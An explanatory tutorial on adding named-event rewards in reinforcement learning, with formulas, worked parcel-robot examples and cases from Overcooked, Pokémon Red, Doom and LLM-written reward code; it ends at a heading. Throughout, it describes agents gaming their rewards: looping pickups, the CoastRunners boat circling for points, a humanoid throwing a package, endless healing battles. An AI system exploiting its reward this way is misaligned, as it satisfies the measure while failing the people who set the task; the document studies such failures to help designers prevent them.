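# Rewarding named events in reinforcement learning: how to add auxiliary reward terms, and how they distort behaviour

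## What an event reward is and why designers add one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things and receiving a number, called the reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a warehouse floor, a chess board, or a video game running in an emulator. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, such as checkmate or a time limit.

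The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network that takes in an observation and puts out a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns a higher return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) uses $\gamma = 0.997$, at which a reward shrinks that much only when it is about 350 steps away.

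The environment reward is the reward that comes with the task itself. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) calls it the natural reward and gives a win or loss in a game, or profit in finance, as typical cases. In Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to study teamwork, two chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, dish it up and carry it to a delivery zone. In the version that *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) uses, both chefs receive a reward of 1.0 when a dish is delivered and nothing for the earlier steps. An event reward is an extra reward for one of those steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, or for anything else that a person can name and a program can detect, such as hitting a wall or opening the menu.

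### The total reward

With event rewards added, the agent trains on a sum:

$$R_{\text{total}}(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, e_k(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action, $a$ the action and $s'$ the state after it. $R$ is the environment reward. Each $e_k$ is the output of a detector, normally 1 if event $k$ happened on that step and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is positive to reward the event and negative to penalise it. Each product $w_k e_k$ is one event term.

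Many papers use versions of this formula. McDonald and Gonzalez add $K$ "behavioral reward functions" to the environment reward. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes Overcooked agents that each receive their own random weights for events such as picking up a plate or dropping an item on a counter, in addition to the usual rewards, so that they develop different habits. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, use the weighted events without $R$ as the private goals of simulated partners. They chose events because human preferences are often about events. For example, a person may like or dislike handling onions but have no opinion on a chef's exact coordinates.

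Detectors can be very simple. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026), which describes another Pokémon Red agent, reads a few values from the game's memory, such as the current map number and whether a battle is on, and uses them to compute events like "entered tall grass". The policy sees just the screen and a record of the squares it has visited, so the designers' knowledge of the game's memory reaches it only through the reward.

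The learning algorithm normally receives only the total reward, so it cannot distinguish a reward of 1.0 for delivering a dish from a reward of 1.0 that the designer assigned to an onion event. Most problems with event terms arise from this.

### Three purposes

The most common reason to add an event term is to speed up learning. An untrained Overcooked agent presses buttons more or less at random, and it has nothing to learn from until it completes the whole chain from onion to delivery and receives its first reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that a task's true measure of performance is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so practitioners often replace it with something easier to learn from. Pokémon Red is an extreme case, since even the first fifth of the game takes tens of thousands of decisions. Pleines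 and colleagues gave their agent 2 points for every completed event, meaning an important battle, a conversation or a step in the story, and describe these rewards as breadcrumbs along the storyline. It is hard to say how much the event rewards contributed, because none of the reported ablations (training runs repeated with one component removed) removes them. The project also had no separate environment reward, so the designers wrote every term themselves.

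A designer may also care how the agent does the task. McDonald and Gonzalez gave their Overcooked agent weights for three events: delivering a dish, putting an onion in the pot and plating a soup. They labelled the weights −1, 0 and 1 as "Discourage", "Neutral" and "Encourage" for the human players. Weights that the policy sees as input, so that a user can change them after training, are called style parameters. The soup gets delivered whether delivery is encouraged or discouraged, but the weight changes which chef the agent prefers to deliver it. Both chefs earn 1.0 for any delivered dish. On "Encourage", the agent earns 2.0 if it delivers the dish itself and 1.0 if its partner does, so it has a reason to get there first. On "Discourage", it earns 0 for its own deliveries and still earns 1.0 for its partner's, so it does better to leave the delivery to the human.

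A weight that encodes a person's preference can also lower the environment reward. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen with orders for both onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so cooking them takes many extra moves. A person who dislikes onions may still want tomato soup.

Negative weights discourage unwanted acts. The navigation system in *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) loses 0.02 whenever a move fails or falls clearly short of the requested distance, which usually means the robot has bumped into something. Mudireddy and Patibandla penalised an agent that had drifted into pressing the A button (32.1% of its actions) or pressing nothing (28.4%). They subtracted 0.1 after three consecutive presses of the same button and a further 0.2 beyond five, with similar penalties for standing still. Movement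 rose from 27.2% of actions to 68.2%, but this increase can't be attributed to the penalties alone, because the designers also removed the Start and Select buttons as part of the same fix.

It matters which of these purposes a term serves, but the code does not show it, because the term is a detector and a weight either way. Roy's (2024) thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts capturing pieces in chess with avoiding obstacles on the way to a destination. Captures tend to go along with winning, so rewarding them gives the agent a hint. An agent that had learned to win would not need the hint, and should ignore it whenever a sacrifice wins the game. Avoiding obstacles is a requirement in its own right, which the agent should not give up to arrive earlier.

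### Prediction tasks and novelty bonuses

Two other techniques get mixed up with event terms. An auxiliary task, in the usual sense, gives the network something extra to predict. Roy writes the combined objective as

$$J_{\text{tot}}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k L_k(\pi)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, each $L_k$ is a training loss (a measure of error) and $\lambda_k$ is its coefficient. The reward stays as it was. In the UNREAL agent, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, introduced, part of the network looks at three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. A correct prediction earns the agent nothing. The prediction error only adjusts the layers that process images, and the policy shares those layers. UNREAL also learns to control things, such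 as how much the pixels in one patch of the screen change, and there it does use made-up rewards. But those rewards train separate policies, and the agent does not use these policies to act. With all its auxiliary tasks together, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance in a set of three-dimensional mazes, against 54% for the same base algorithm without them.

The same event can be used in training as a prediction target or as a reward. Roy cites work by Lample and Chaplot, who trained an agent to predict whether enemies were present in a video game. Rewarding the agent for having an enemy in view would have encouraged it to look for enemies. Terminology varies: *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "reward auxiliary tasks" for terms that directly augment the reward. Such a term is an event term if it rewards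 a nameable event.

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely or never seen, rather than for a named event. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus for a familiar state typically falls as training goes on. Pleines and colleagues used a crude variant, adding 0.005 for every map square the agent had not yet visited in the current episode. An event term would have rewarded arriving in Cerulean City, because a designer knew that the story leads there. Some rewards could count as either, such as the 0.01 the scene-graph robot receives whenever an object comes into view for the first time.

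### Which policy is best, and which policy training finds

An agent with added rewards trains on the sum of those rewards and the environment reward, but its designer judges it on the environment reward alone. Reviewing the theory, Bahrpeyma asks whether a policy that is best for the sum is also best for the environment reward, and whether the sum is easier to learn from. Adding rewards to speed up learning is generally called *reward shaping*, and *ARMS* (2026) notes in passing that it may also change the learned policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) similarly distinguishes reward that defines a task from reward that leaves "bread crumbs" for learning it, and credits the distinction to Sorg.

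In the Pokémon experiments, an added reward term changed which policy was best. In one variant the agent chose its own first Pokémon, and it kept taking Charmander, although Squirtle does better against Brock, the first major opponent. Choosing a Pokémon triggers an event reward immediately, and Charmander is one step closer. Pleines and colleagues attribute the preference to discounting, which favours the choice that is rewarded soonest. At $\gamma = 0.997$, delaying a reward of 2 by one step reduces its value by 0.006. The reward of 2 for beating Brock is more than 3,000 steps away, so it is worth less than 0.00025 at the moment of choosing. On that comparison, Charmander is the better choice under the rewards the agent was given, and longer training would not change its preference. If only beating Brock had been rewarded, one extra step at the start would have mattered very little compared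 with a surer or quicker win.

The bonus for new map squares shows the other effect, which is to change the policy that training reaches. Without the bonus, the agent completed none of the seven milestones and saw an average of 35 squares near its starting point, while with it the agent completed an average of 4.19 milestones. The rewards for story events were available in both conditions, so a policy that explored and collected them would have earned more than staying near the start in either one. Training without the bonus never found such a policy. An auxiliary prediction loss can have only this effect, because it leaves the reward unchanged and so cannot change which policy earns the highest return.

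One often cannot tell from the results which of the two effects occurred. When Pleines and colleagues made the bonus for new squares ten times larger, the agent did almost nothing but explore, avoided battles and averaged 1.04 milestones. Exploring may have become the highest-reward way to play, or it may only have been the first rewarding behaviour that training found, and the agent never got past it.

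What a designer should do next depends on whether the added reward has changed the best policy. If it has, a better algorithm or a longer run takes the agent further in the wrong direction, so the designer has to change the reward itself. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for the change in a score attached to each state, leaves the best policies as they were. But training stops after a finite number of steps with whatever policy it has reached, so two rewards with the same best policy can still produce quite different agents. A change in the best policy is a fault if the term was meant only to speed up learning, but it is often the purpose of a term that expresses a preference or a prohibition.

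### A parcel robot

In a small example, a robot receives an environment reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and none for anything else. Delivery ends the episode. It comes four steps after pickup, so if the robot picks up the parcel at step $t$, it receives the 10 at step $t + 4$. The discount factor is 0.9.

A robot that moves at random will rarely fetch the parcel and then also find the recipient. The designer therefore writes a detector that outputs 1 on the step when the robot picks up the parcel and 0 on every other step, and adds a bonus $b$ for it:

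$$R_{\text{total}} = R + b \cdot e_{\text{pickup}}$$

The designer still has to decide how large $b$ should be and whether the robot may earn it again by putting the parcel down and picking it back up.

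## Choosing the events and writing their detectors

The designer of the parcel robot chose to reward picking up the parcel, which is a step towards the outcome. Two other candidates were the parcel reaching the recipient, which is the outcome itself, and the robot braking gently on the way, which is a way of acting. Each choice rests on a different assumption about how the robot will do the job.

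### Outcomes, steps and manners

An outcome event assumes the least about how a task should be done. The designer only has to recognise the finished state, and the robot may reach it in any way it finds. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how this freedom can lead to unwanted behaviour. A simulated humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. If the reward is mainly for getting the package to the target, the humanoid may throw it.

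Rewarding a step event assumes that good solutions include the step and that taking it usually brings the agent closer to completing the task. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward for picking up dirt. The robot can collect the reward again by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up, which leaves the floor no cleaner.

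A manner event assumes that the designer wants the behaviour even when it slows the task down. It normally has to hold throughout, since a robot that brakes gently once and then rams a wall has not met the requirement. Fu and colleagues make this difference exact. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the event occurs at step $t$. Leaving aside randomness in the environment, the probability $P_t$ that it occurs at least once from step $t$ onwards is

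$$P_t = p_t + (1 - p_t)\,P_{t+1}$$

and the probability that it occurs at every step from $t$ onwards is

$$P_t = p_t\,P_{t+1}$$

"At least once" suits reaching a goal, and "at every step" suits keeping a balance or avoiding collisions. In one test, a robotic arm threw a block at a target. When the arm was trained on "at least once", the block came within 0.25 of the target, compared with 0.36 for "at every step". The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the spread across the five trials.

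An ordinary event term matches neither formula because it adds its weight every time the event occurs, so two pickups earn more than one. A designer who means "at least once" has to write that condition into the detector.

### The name and the detector

A detector for "picked up an onion" is easy to write. It compares the chef's hands before and after the step and outputs 1 if they were empty and now hold an onion. "Helped the partner" is much harder to detect, because the program would have to infer what the partner was trying to do and whether the agent made it go better. An onion on the counter helps a partner who is waiting for one, but gets in the way if the partner needs the space. To find out which of their Overcooked agents helped people most, Yu and colleagues asked the people to rank them. They also counted how often players passed onions across the middle counter, which is a reasonable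 proxy for help in a kitchen where passing is efficient, but not in every kitchen.

Short names can also leave choices unspecified. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a language model write reward code from one-sentence instructions. One instruction, to make a four-legged robot lie down, didn't say which way up the robot should lie, so a user had to watch the result and specify it. Xie and colleagues also point out that a person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. A detector that measures the door's angle outputs 1 either way, although pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture.

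### The Overcooked event list

Yu and colleagues list their Overcooked events in an appendix. Most are simple actions: taking an onion, tomato or dish from its dispenser, putting an item on the counter or picking it up again, placing an ingredient in the pot, lifting a finished soup out with a dish, and delivering it. The others count only under certain conditions.

Four of the conditional events concern placing an ingredient. They depend on the highest order reward that the chefs can still earn from that pot, before the placement ($V$) and after it ($V'$):

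- A valid placement leaves $V' > 0$, so the pot can still become a soup that someone ordered.
- An optimal placement does not lower the value, so $V' \geq V$.
- A catastrophic placement takes a pot from $V > 0$ to $V' = 0$.
- A useless placement goes into a pot where $V$ was already 0.

In the kitchen with the faraway tomatoes, a soup of three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20, and a mixed soup is worth nothing. The placements then work out as follows.

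| In the pot | Ingredient added | $V \to V'$ | Conditional events |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | onion | 20 → 20 | valid, optimal |
| one onion | onion | 20 → 20 | valid, optimal |
| one onion | tomato | 20 → 0 | catastrophic |
| one onion, one tomato | either | 0 → 0 | useless |

A plain reward for placing an ingredient would be the same in all four rows, so an agent could earn it by spoiling soups. Rewarding only optimal placements guards against that. The catastrophic event marks the moment a soup is lost, and later additions to the same pot count as useless rather than as further catastrophes. "Valid" is a weaker condition than "optimal". The difference matters in another kitchen, where customers also order a soup of one onion and two tomatoes. There, adding a tomato to a pot that holds an onion is valid, but it is optimal only if the mixed soup earns at least as much as the best soup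 the pot could have become.

As the definitions are worded, adding an ingredient to a ruined pot counts as optimal as well as useless, because the pot's value is already 0 and the ingredient does not lower it. Unless the code also requires the placement to be valid, an agent can earn the reward for optimal placements by filling a ruined pot.

A dish pickup must meet two conditions to count as "useful". First, no dish may be lying on the counter, so the agent earns nothing for fetching a new dish when it could use one already there. Second, the players must be holding fewer dishes than there are soups cooking or ready, so the agent earns nothing for collecting dishes that nobody needs. The first condition can be wrong, for example when the dish on the counter is at the far end of the kitchen and the dispenser is close by. Every such condition relies on the designer's assumptions about how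 to cook well, and Yu and colleagues name the need for this domain knowledge as a limitation of their method.

Three further events apply only in the kitchen with faraway tomatoes. When training the agent that would later play with people, Yu and colleagues gave it 10 for a useful tomato pickup, 5 for an optimal tomato placement and −15 for putting a tomato into an empty pot. A tomato pickup is useful if the partner is not already holding a tomato and some unfilled pot contains only tomatoes. An agent that starts a tomato soup therefore loses 10 (5 − 15), while one that fetches a tomato for a soup already under way earns 15 (10 + 5). Of the listed events, these come about the closest to rewarding help for the partner, but their detectors do not check who started the soup. With these values, an agent that makes a whole tomato soup alone loses 10 on the first tomato and earns 15 on each of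 the other two, for a total of 20.

The same list of events also helped create simulated partners with odd preferences. In the tomato kitchens, the weight for a catastrophic placement was either 0 or 10, so some partners earned a reward for ruining soups.

### Pickups, health and ammunition in Doom

*Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) used event terms of all three kinds to train an early agent for Doom, a first-person shooting game. The score, kills minus suicides, gave the agent little to learn from, because a kill requires finding an enemy, aiming, and hitting it with a slow rocket. The agent had two networks. For the one that fought enemies, Lample and Chaplot added a reward for picking up health packs, weapons and ammunition, and penalties for losing health and for shooting or losing ammunition. The other network, which explored a map without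 enemies, earned a reward for each item it picked up, a penalty for walking on lava, and a small reward proportional to the distance it had travelled since the last step, which stopped it from turning in circles.

The ammunition penalty had already failed on a simpler first version of the agent, which fired constantly so that it would hit any enemy that walked into the line of fire. It kept firing under a small penalty and never fired under a large one. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agent could not reliably detect enemies.

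No size of penalty would have worked. Suppose that a shot kills with probability $p$, a kill earns a reward of $k$ and each shot incurs a penalty of $c$. Shooting increases expected reward when $pk > c$. If an agent can see enemies, $p$ is high when one is in its sights and low otherwise, so a suitable $c$ discourages only the wasted shots. If it cannot see them, $p$ is the same average all the time, so the agent either always shoots or never does, whatever the value of $c$.

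The designer wanted to discourage wasting ammunition, but the detector only registered using it, so the agent had to recognise for itself when a shot was worth taking. Lample and Chaplot improved the agent's perception with the enemy-prediction task mentioned earlier. After a few hours the network's predictions were right 90% of the time, and the agent performed better in every scenario they tried. They kept the ammunition penalty in the final reward.

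### Four terms in Pokémon Red

Pleines and colleagues wrote a reward for Pokémon Red with four terms, all computed from the game's memory. Two are the rewards for completed events and new map squares described earlier. The other two depend on the health and levels of the creatures in the player's party.

The event term gives every event the same reward. It adds 2 for collecting an optional potion from a character and 2 for defeating Misty, the second gym leader, whose badge Pleines and colleagues class as mandatory. In the standard setup, 85% of evaluation episodes reached Misty's city but only 27% included a win against her, since the agent could go on to the next city without beating her. Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need a stronger reward.

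The healing term applies whenever the party gains health. It takes each creature's gain as a fraction of that creature's maximum health, adds up the fractions and multiplies the total by 2.5. Bringing one creature from almost no health to full health earns nearly 2.5, more than completing an event. Pleines and colleagues meant the term to reward going up a level, using a potion and visiting a Pokémon Center, where the player's creatures recover. But the detector reads only the health values, so it also rewards health gained in other ways. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that drains health from the opponent, so the battles went on almost without end. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle, and none reached the next city. Without the healing term,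 agents reached it in 26% of the Bulbasaur episodes. In several other setups, agents in at least one training run in five settled on fighting near the starting town and going home to be healed by the player's mother.

Yet removing the term made most agents worse. The Squirtle agent's average fell from 4.19 milestones to 3.94 because it stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. When all of a player's creatures faint, the game sends the player back to the last Center visited. An agent that had visited none had to walk from the starting town, and this happened eight or nine times per episode. Rewarding Center visits would have kept this benefit without rewarding the Zubat battles, though the agent could still have made pointless visits.

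The level term adds up the levels of the whole party. Each level is worth 0.5 until the total reaches 22 and 0.125 after that, to discourage endless training against weak opponents. Removing this term gave the best result of any agent in the study, 4.60 milestones, although the spread between runs was wide. Without it, the strongest creature still ended at about level 27.5, but the average party shrank from 3.5 creatures to 1.6. Catching a creature raises the sum just as training one does, and the agent trained with the term seems to have put effort into catching. Pleines and colleagues suspect that without the term the agent concentrated on the event rewards, most of which come from battles that raise levels anyway.

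### Detectors that read program state

All the detectors so far read values inside a program. They are fast and exact, and they usually go wrong because a correct value does not mean what the event's name suggests. Mudireddy and Patibandla rewarded movement in Pokémon Red, and early agents collected the reward by pacing between two squares. Their first version also counted each press of a direction key as a step, but in this game the first press only turns the character, so the agent spun on the spot.

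Such a fault shows up as an event count that rises while progress on the task does not. A falling count of bad events does not prove progress. After Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for looping, the share of episodes that they classified as loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. But they classified episodes by repeated visits to a square and repeated button patterns, which the penalties also target.

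Outside a simulator, a detector may have no such values to read. If a robot arm relies on a camera to locate a block, the detector doesn't receive the block's coordinates and has to identify the event from the image.

### Detectors trained on examples

One way to get such a detector is to collect states in which the event has happened and train a classifier, a network that outputs how likely a new state is to be of the same kind. The classifier also needs negative examples, which came from an agent acting at random in the simple version that Fu and colleagues tested. After training, they froze the classifier and used its output as the reward.

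However, a policy in training soon reaches states that resemble neither set, and some of them may get a high score by accident. Training then steers the policy towards those states. In one of the tests, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With the frozen classifier, it finished on average 2.71 metres from the goal under "at every step", having made almost no progress, and 3.93 metres away under "at least once", which was further than where it started.

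Fu and colleagues' own method keeps retraining the classifier, with recent states from the current policy as the negative examples. If the policy finds a state that scores well without being a success, the next round of training marks that state down. A policy that really succeeds would also have its successes marked as negatives, so the classifier has a special form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

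Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The program already has this value, and training fits $p$. The reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $\log p - \log \pi$, so it depends on the learned score for the event and on how predictable the policy's action was.

With this method, the crawling robot finished about 0.6 metres from the goal under either formula. In a task where an arm pushed an object using camera images, the final distance was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.25 for the frozen classifier. In both tasks, the learned detector did better than an exact reward of 1 inside the goal area and 0 elsewhere, probably because its score rises gradually as the agent gets closer. In a small maze, it did worse than the exact reward. The method also needs many examples, between 500 and 10,000 success states for each of the three tasks.

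A learned detector can miscount events, so when the score rises, someone has to look at high-scoring rollouts and check that the event really happened.

### Detectors that a language model writes

Language models can also write the reward code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups together methods in which the model supplies the reward and ordinary reinforcement learning produces the policy. The best-known example is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained a policy on each, picked the best by a task score, and gave GPT-4 a record of how each component of the reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions, and the process ran for five rounds in all. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts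 on 83% of 29 tasks. Leaving out the record of components lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%, which is a good reason to log each event term separately, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Many terms in such code measure a distance or a speed rather than detect an event, but they go wrong in similar ways. The mildest fault is that the code does not run. Xie and colleagues ran each piece of code and returned the error messages to the model, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

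Code that runs may still misread the environment or leave something out. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined reward code for small grid worlds where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Some of the code used the wrong numbers for actions, so a detector for one action responded to another. Some read undocumented data fields. In Text2Reward, a reward for opening a door omitted the change in the door's position, and learning suffered.

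Other code rewards the wrong thing too often. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, accumulated a high reward and solved the task about 5% of the time. Their system raises a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, then asks the language model for a revision. On this task the success rate was 2.3% without any added reward, 58.3% with code written in one attempt, and 97.6% after revisions. The success rate with one-attempt code varied widely between runs. In another grid world, one-attempt code did worse than no added reward, with a success rate of 38.2% against 64.4%.

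The warning can be wrong, because an agent halfway to learning the task may also earn a high reward with few successes. In a small rerun on a third task, switching the warning off raised success from 71% to 100%. Revising also helps less when the first prompt is better. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a first prompt that fully described the environment and listed common mistakes. All the code then passed their interface checks, and none of six comparisons between first attempts and revised code showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. A complete description of the actions and data fields is therefore an easy precaution.

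The hardest fault to notice is a policy that succeeds in the wrong way. When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on the package task, the humanoid threw the package to the target, and this counted as a success. Their own system splits the instruction into subtasks such as "stand behind the package". GPT-5 scores each subtask from video of the rollouts and explains the failures, and the system uses this feedback to revise the code. On four humanoid tasks, the system succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely, as judged by GPT-4.1. Both models come from the same developer, so they may miss the same faults. Ma and colleagues used human judges in a smaller test. A person described in words how a running humanoid should improve, and most of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait to that of the original Eureka policy, although it was slower.

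### A checklist for one event

For the parcel robot's pickup event, the designer can go through these steps before a long training run:

1. Decide whether the event is an outcome, a step or a manner. Pickup is a step, so look for ways to deliver the parcel without it, such as pushing it along the floor, and decide whether they are acceptable.
2. Write down exactly what the detector reads, and list everything else that could produce the same reading. If it reads the weight on the gripper, any heavy object will trigger it.
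3. Run the detector on recorded cases with known answers, including near misses such as a parcel that slips after a second.
4. Check that the policy can observe what separates a good instance of the event from a bad one. If the robot should pick up only parcels addressed to this building, it has to be able to read the label.
5. During a short training run, log the event count and the number of deliveries separately.
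6. Watch the rollouts with the most pickups, and some of the successful deliveries as well.

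## Paying for an event so that it cannot be collected in a loop

Even if the detector is always right, the pickup bonus can ruin the parcel robot's training, because the robot can put the parcel down and pick it up again to collect another bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported an early case of this kind of failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

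*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar failure in a soccer-playing agent. Its designers had added a reward for touching the ball, so the agent stayed beside the ball and touched it as often as it could.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, puts the bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back gives a total of 1. The example has no discounting, so the bicycle can collect unlimited reward by continuing to go back and forth.

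In the most famous loop, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, but by OpenAI's account they were the game's own score, not a reward added for training. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

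If an added term causes a loop, the designer can remove the term or change how it gives reward. But the environment's own reward caused the boat's loop, so a method that leaves the best policy for that reward unchanged would have left the boat circling too.

### The parcel robot never delivers

Suppose the designer sets the bonus for picking up the parcel to 2. As before, delivery earns 10 and comes four steps after pickup, and the discount factor is 0.9. Measured from the moment of pickup, a robot that delivers straight away has a return of

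$$2 + 0.9^4 \times 10 = 2 + 6.56 = 8.56$$

The robot can also drop the parcel on the next step and pick it up again on the step after that. It then earns 2 every two steps, for a return of

$$2 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.81^2 \times 2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.81} = 10.53$$

At each pickup, continuing the loop is worth 10.53 and stopping to deliver is worth 8.56. The robot faces the same choice at every new pickup, so looping for a while and then delivering is also worse than continuing to loop. The best policy under this reward therefore never delivers the parcel.

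A higher discount factor, which usually makes an agent give more weight to distant rewards, makes the problem worse. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop is worth 100.5 and delivery 11.6. A small enough bonus would make delivery the better choice again, but how small depends on the discount factor, the length of the loop and the distance to the recipient.

### Once-only payments, caps and charges

The simplest fix is to reward only the first pickup in each episode. Looping then yields a total reward of 2, while delivery still yields 8.56, so the robot delivers.

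The program has to record whether it has already given the reward, and the policy should receive this record as input. Otherwise, two situations may look identical to the robot even though a pickup earns 2 in one and nothing in the other. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, encountered this problem with agents that look for bugs in games. An agent tests whether a wall is solid by walking into it. If the wall is solid, the agent stays in place and the game's state doesn't change, so an agent rewarded for this test could repeat it forever. Ariyurek and colleagues added a second grid to the state to record which interactions the agent has already tried.

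A once-only bonus can still change the best policy. Suppose that instead of picking up the parcel, the robot could push it along the floor, starting on the same step. Pushing takes a shorter route and delivers one step sooner, for a return of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. Carrying is worth 6.56 without the bonus, so pushing is better. With the bonus, carrying is worth 8.56, so the robot carries the parcel. The Pokémon Red agent that preferred Charmander because it was one step closer is another such case, since a player chooses a first Pokémon only once.

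A cap pays for a limited number of events. The grid that Ariyurek and colleagues used can support one, because it stores how many times each interaction has happened and keeps separate counts for each direction. With a cap of three, the parcel robot's best plan is to pick the parcel up, drop it, pick it up, drop it, pick it up a third time and then deliver it:

$$2 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.81^2 \times 8.56 = 9.24$$

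The cap limits the time an agent wastes repeating the event, but the agent still has an incentive to repeat it until it reaches the cap. A cap makes more sense for an event that a good policy would repeat, such as picking up three different parcels, although a detector that triggers the reward once for each parcel would work better.

Another repair is to penalise undoing the event. If the robot loses 2 whenever it drops the parcel, a loop earns $2 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0.2$ and looping forever earns 1.05, so the robot delivers the parcel instead. The loop still has a small positive value because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted. That value grows if the robot waits longer before dropping the parcel. After ten steps, the discounted penalty is only 0.70, so the robot keeps 1.30 of the 2. To cancel the bonus exactly, the penalty must account for the time between the two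 events.

The healing term in Pokémon Red had no such charge for lost health, which is why the endless battles with Zubats paid so well.

### Paying for a change in potential

A potential is a score that the designer attaches to each state. Ng and colleagues write it as $\Phi$ and pay the agent for the discounted change in the score:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the parcel robot, let $\Phi = 1$ while it is holding the parcel and $\Phi = 0$ otherwise. The formula then gives these payments:

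- Picking up the parcel earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$.
- Each further step of holding it earns $0.9 \times 1 - 1 = -0.1$.
- Dropping it earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$.

If the robot drops the parcel one step after picking it up, the discounted rewards for the loop add up to $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. If it holds the parcel for one more step before dropping it, they add up to $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.81 \times 1 = 0$. The small penalty for holding offsets the discounting of the later penalty for dropping, so the total is zero however long the loop lasts.

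Delivery also ends the holding, so it brings a charge of 1 along with the reward of 10. Over the whole trip from pickup to delivery, the added payments sum to

$$0.9 - 0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) - 0.6561 = 0$$

and the return is 6.56, the same as with no bonus at all. If the designer wants the pickup itself to pay 2, as before, a potential of 2.22 does this, with a charge of 0.22 for each step of holding and 2.22 for letting go.

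The table compares the payment rules, with all returns measured from the first pickup or the start of the push.

| Payment for pickup | Carry and deliver | Loop forever | Push | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 0 | 7.29 | push |
| 2 every time | 8.56 | 10.53 | 7.29 | loop forever |
| 2 the first time only | 8.56 | 2 | 7.29 | carry |
| 2 for each of the first three | 8.56 | 4.93 | 7.29 | loop twice, then carry (9.24) |
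| 2 every time, −2 for each drop | 8.56 | 1.05 | 7.29 | carry |
| Potential difference, $\Phi = 1$ while holding | 6.56 | 0 | 7.29 | push |

All four repairs stop the endless loop, but only the potential difference also leaves pushing as the best way to deliver the parcel.

### The theorem and its proof

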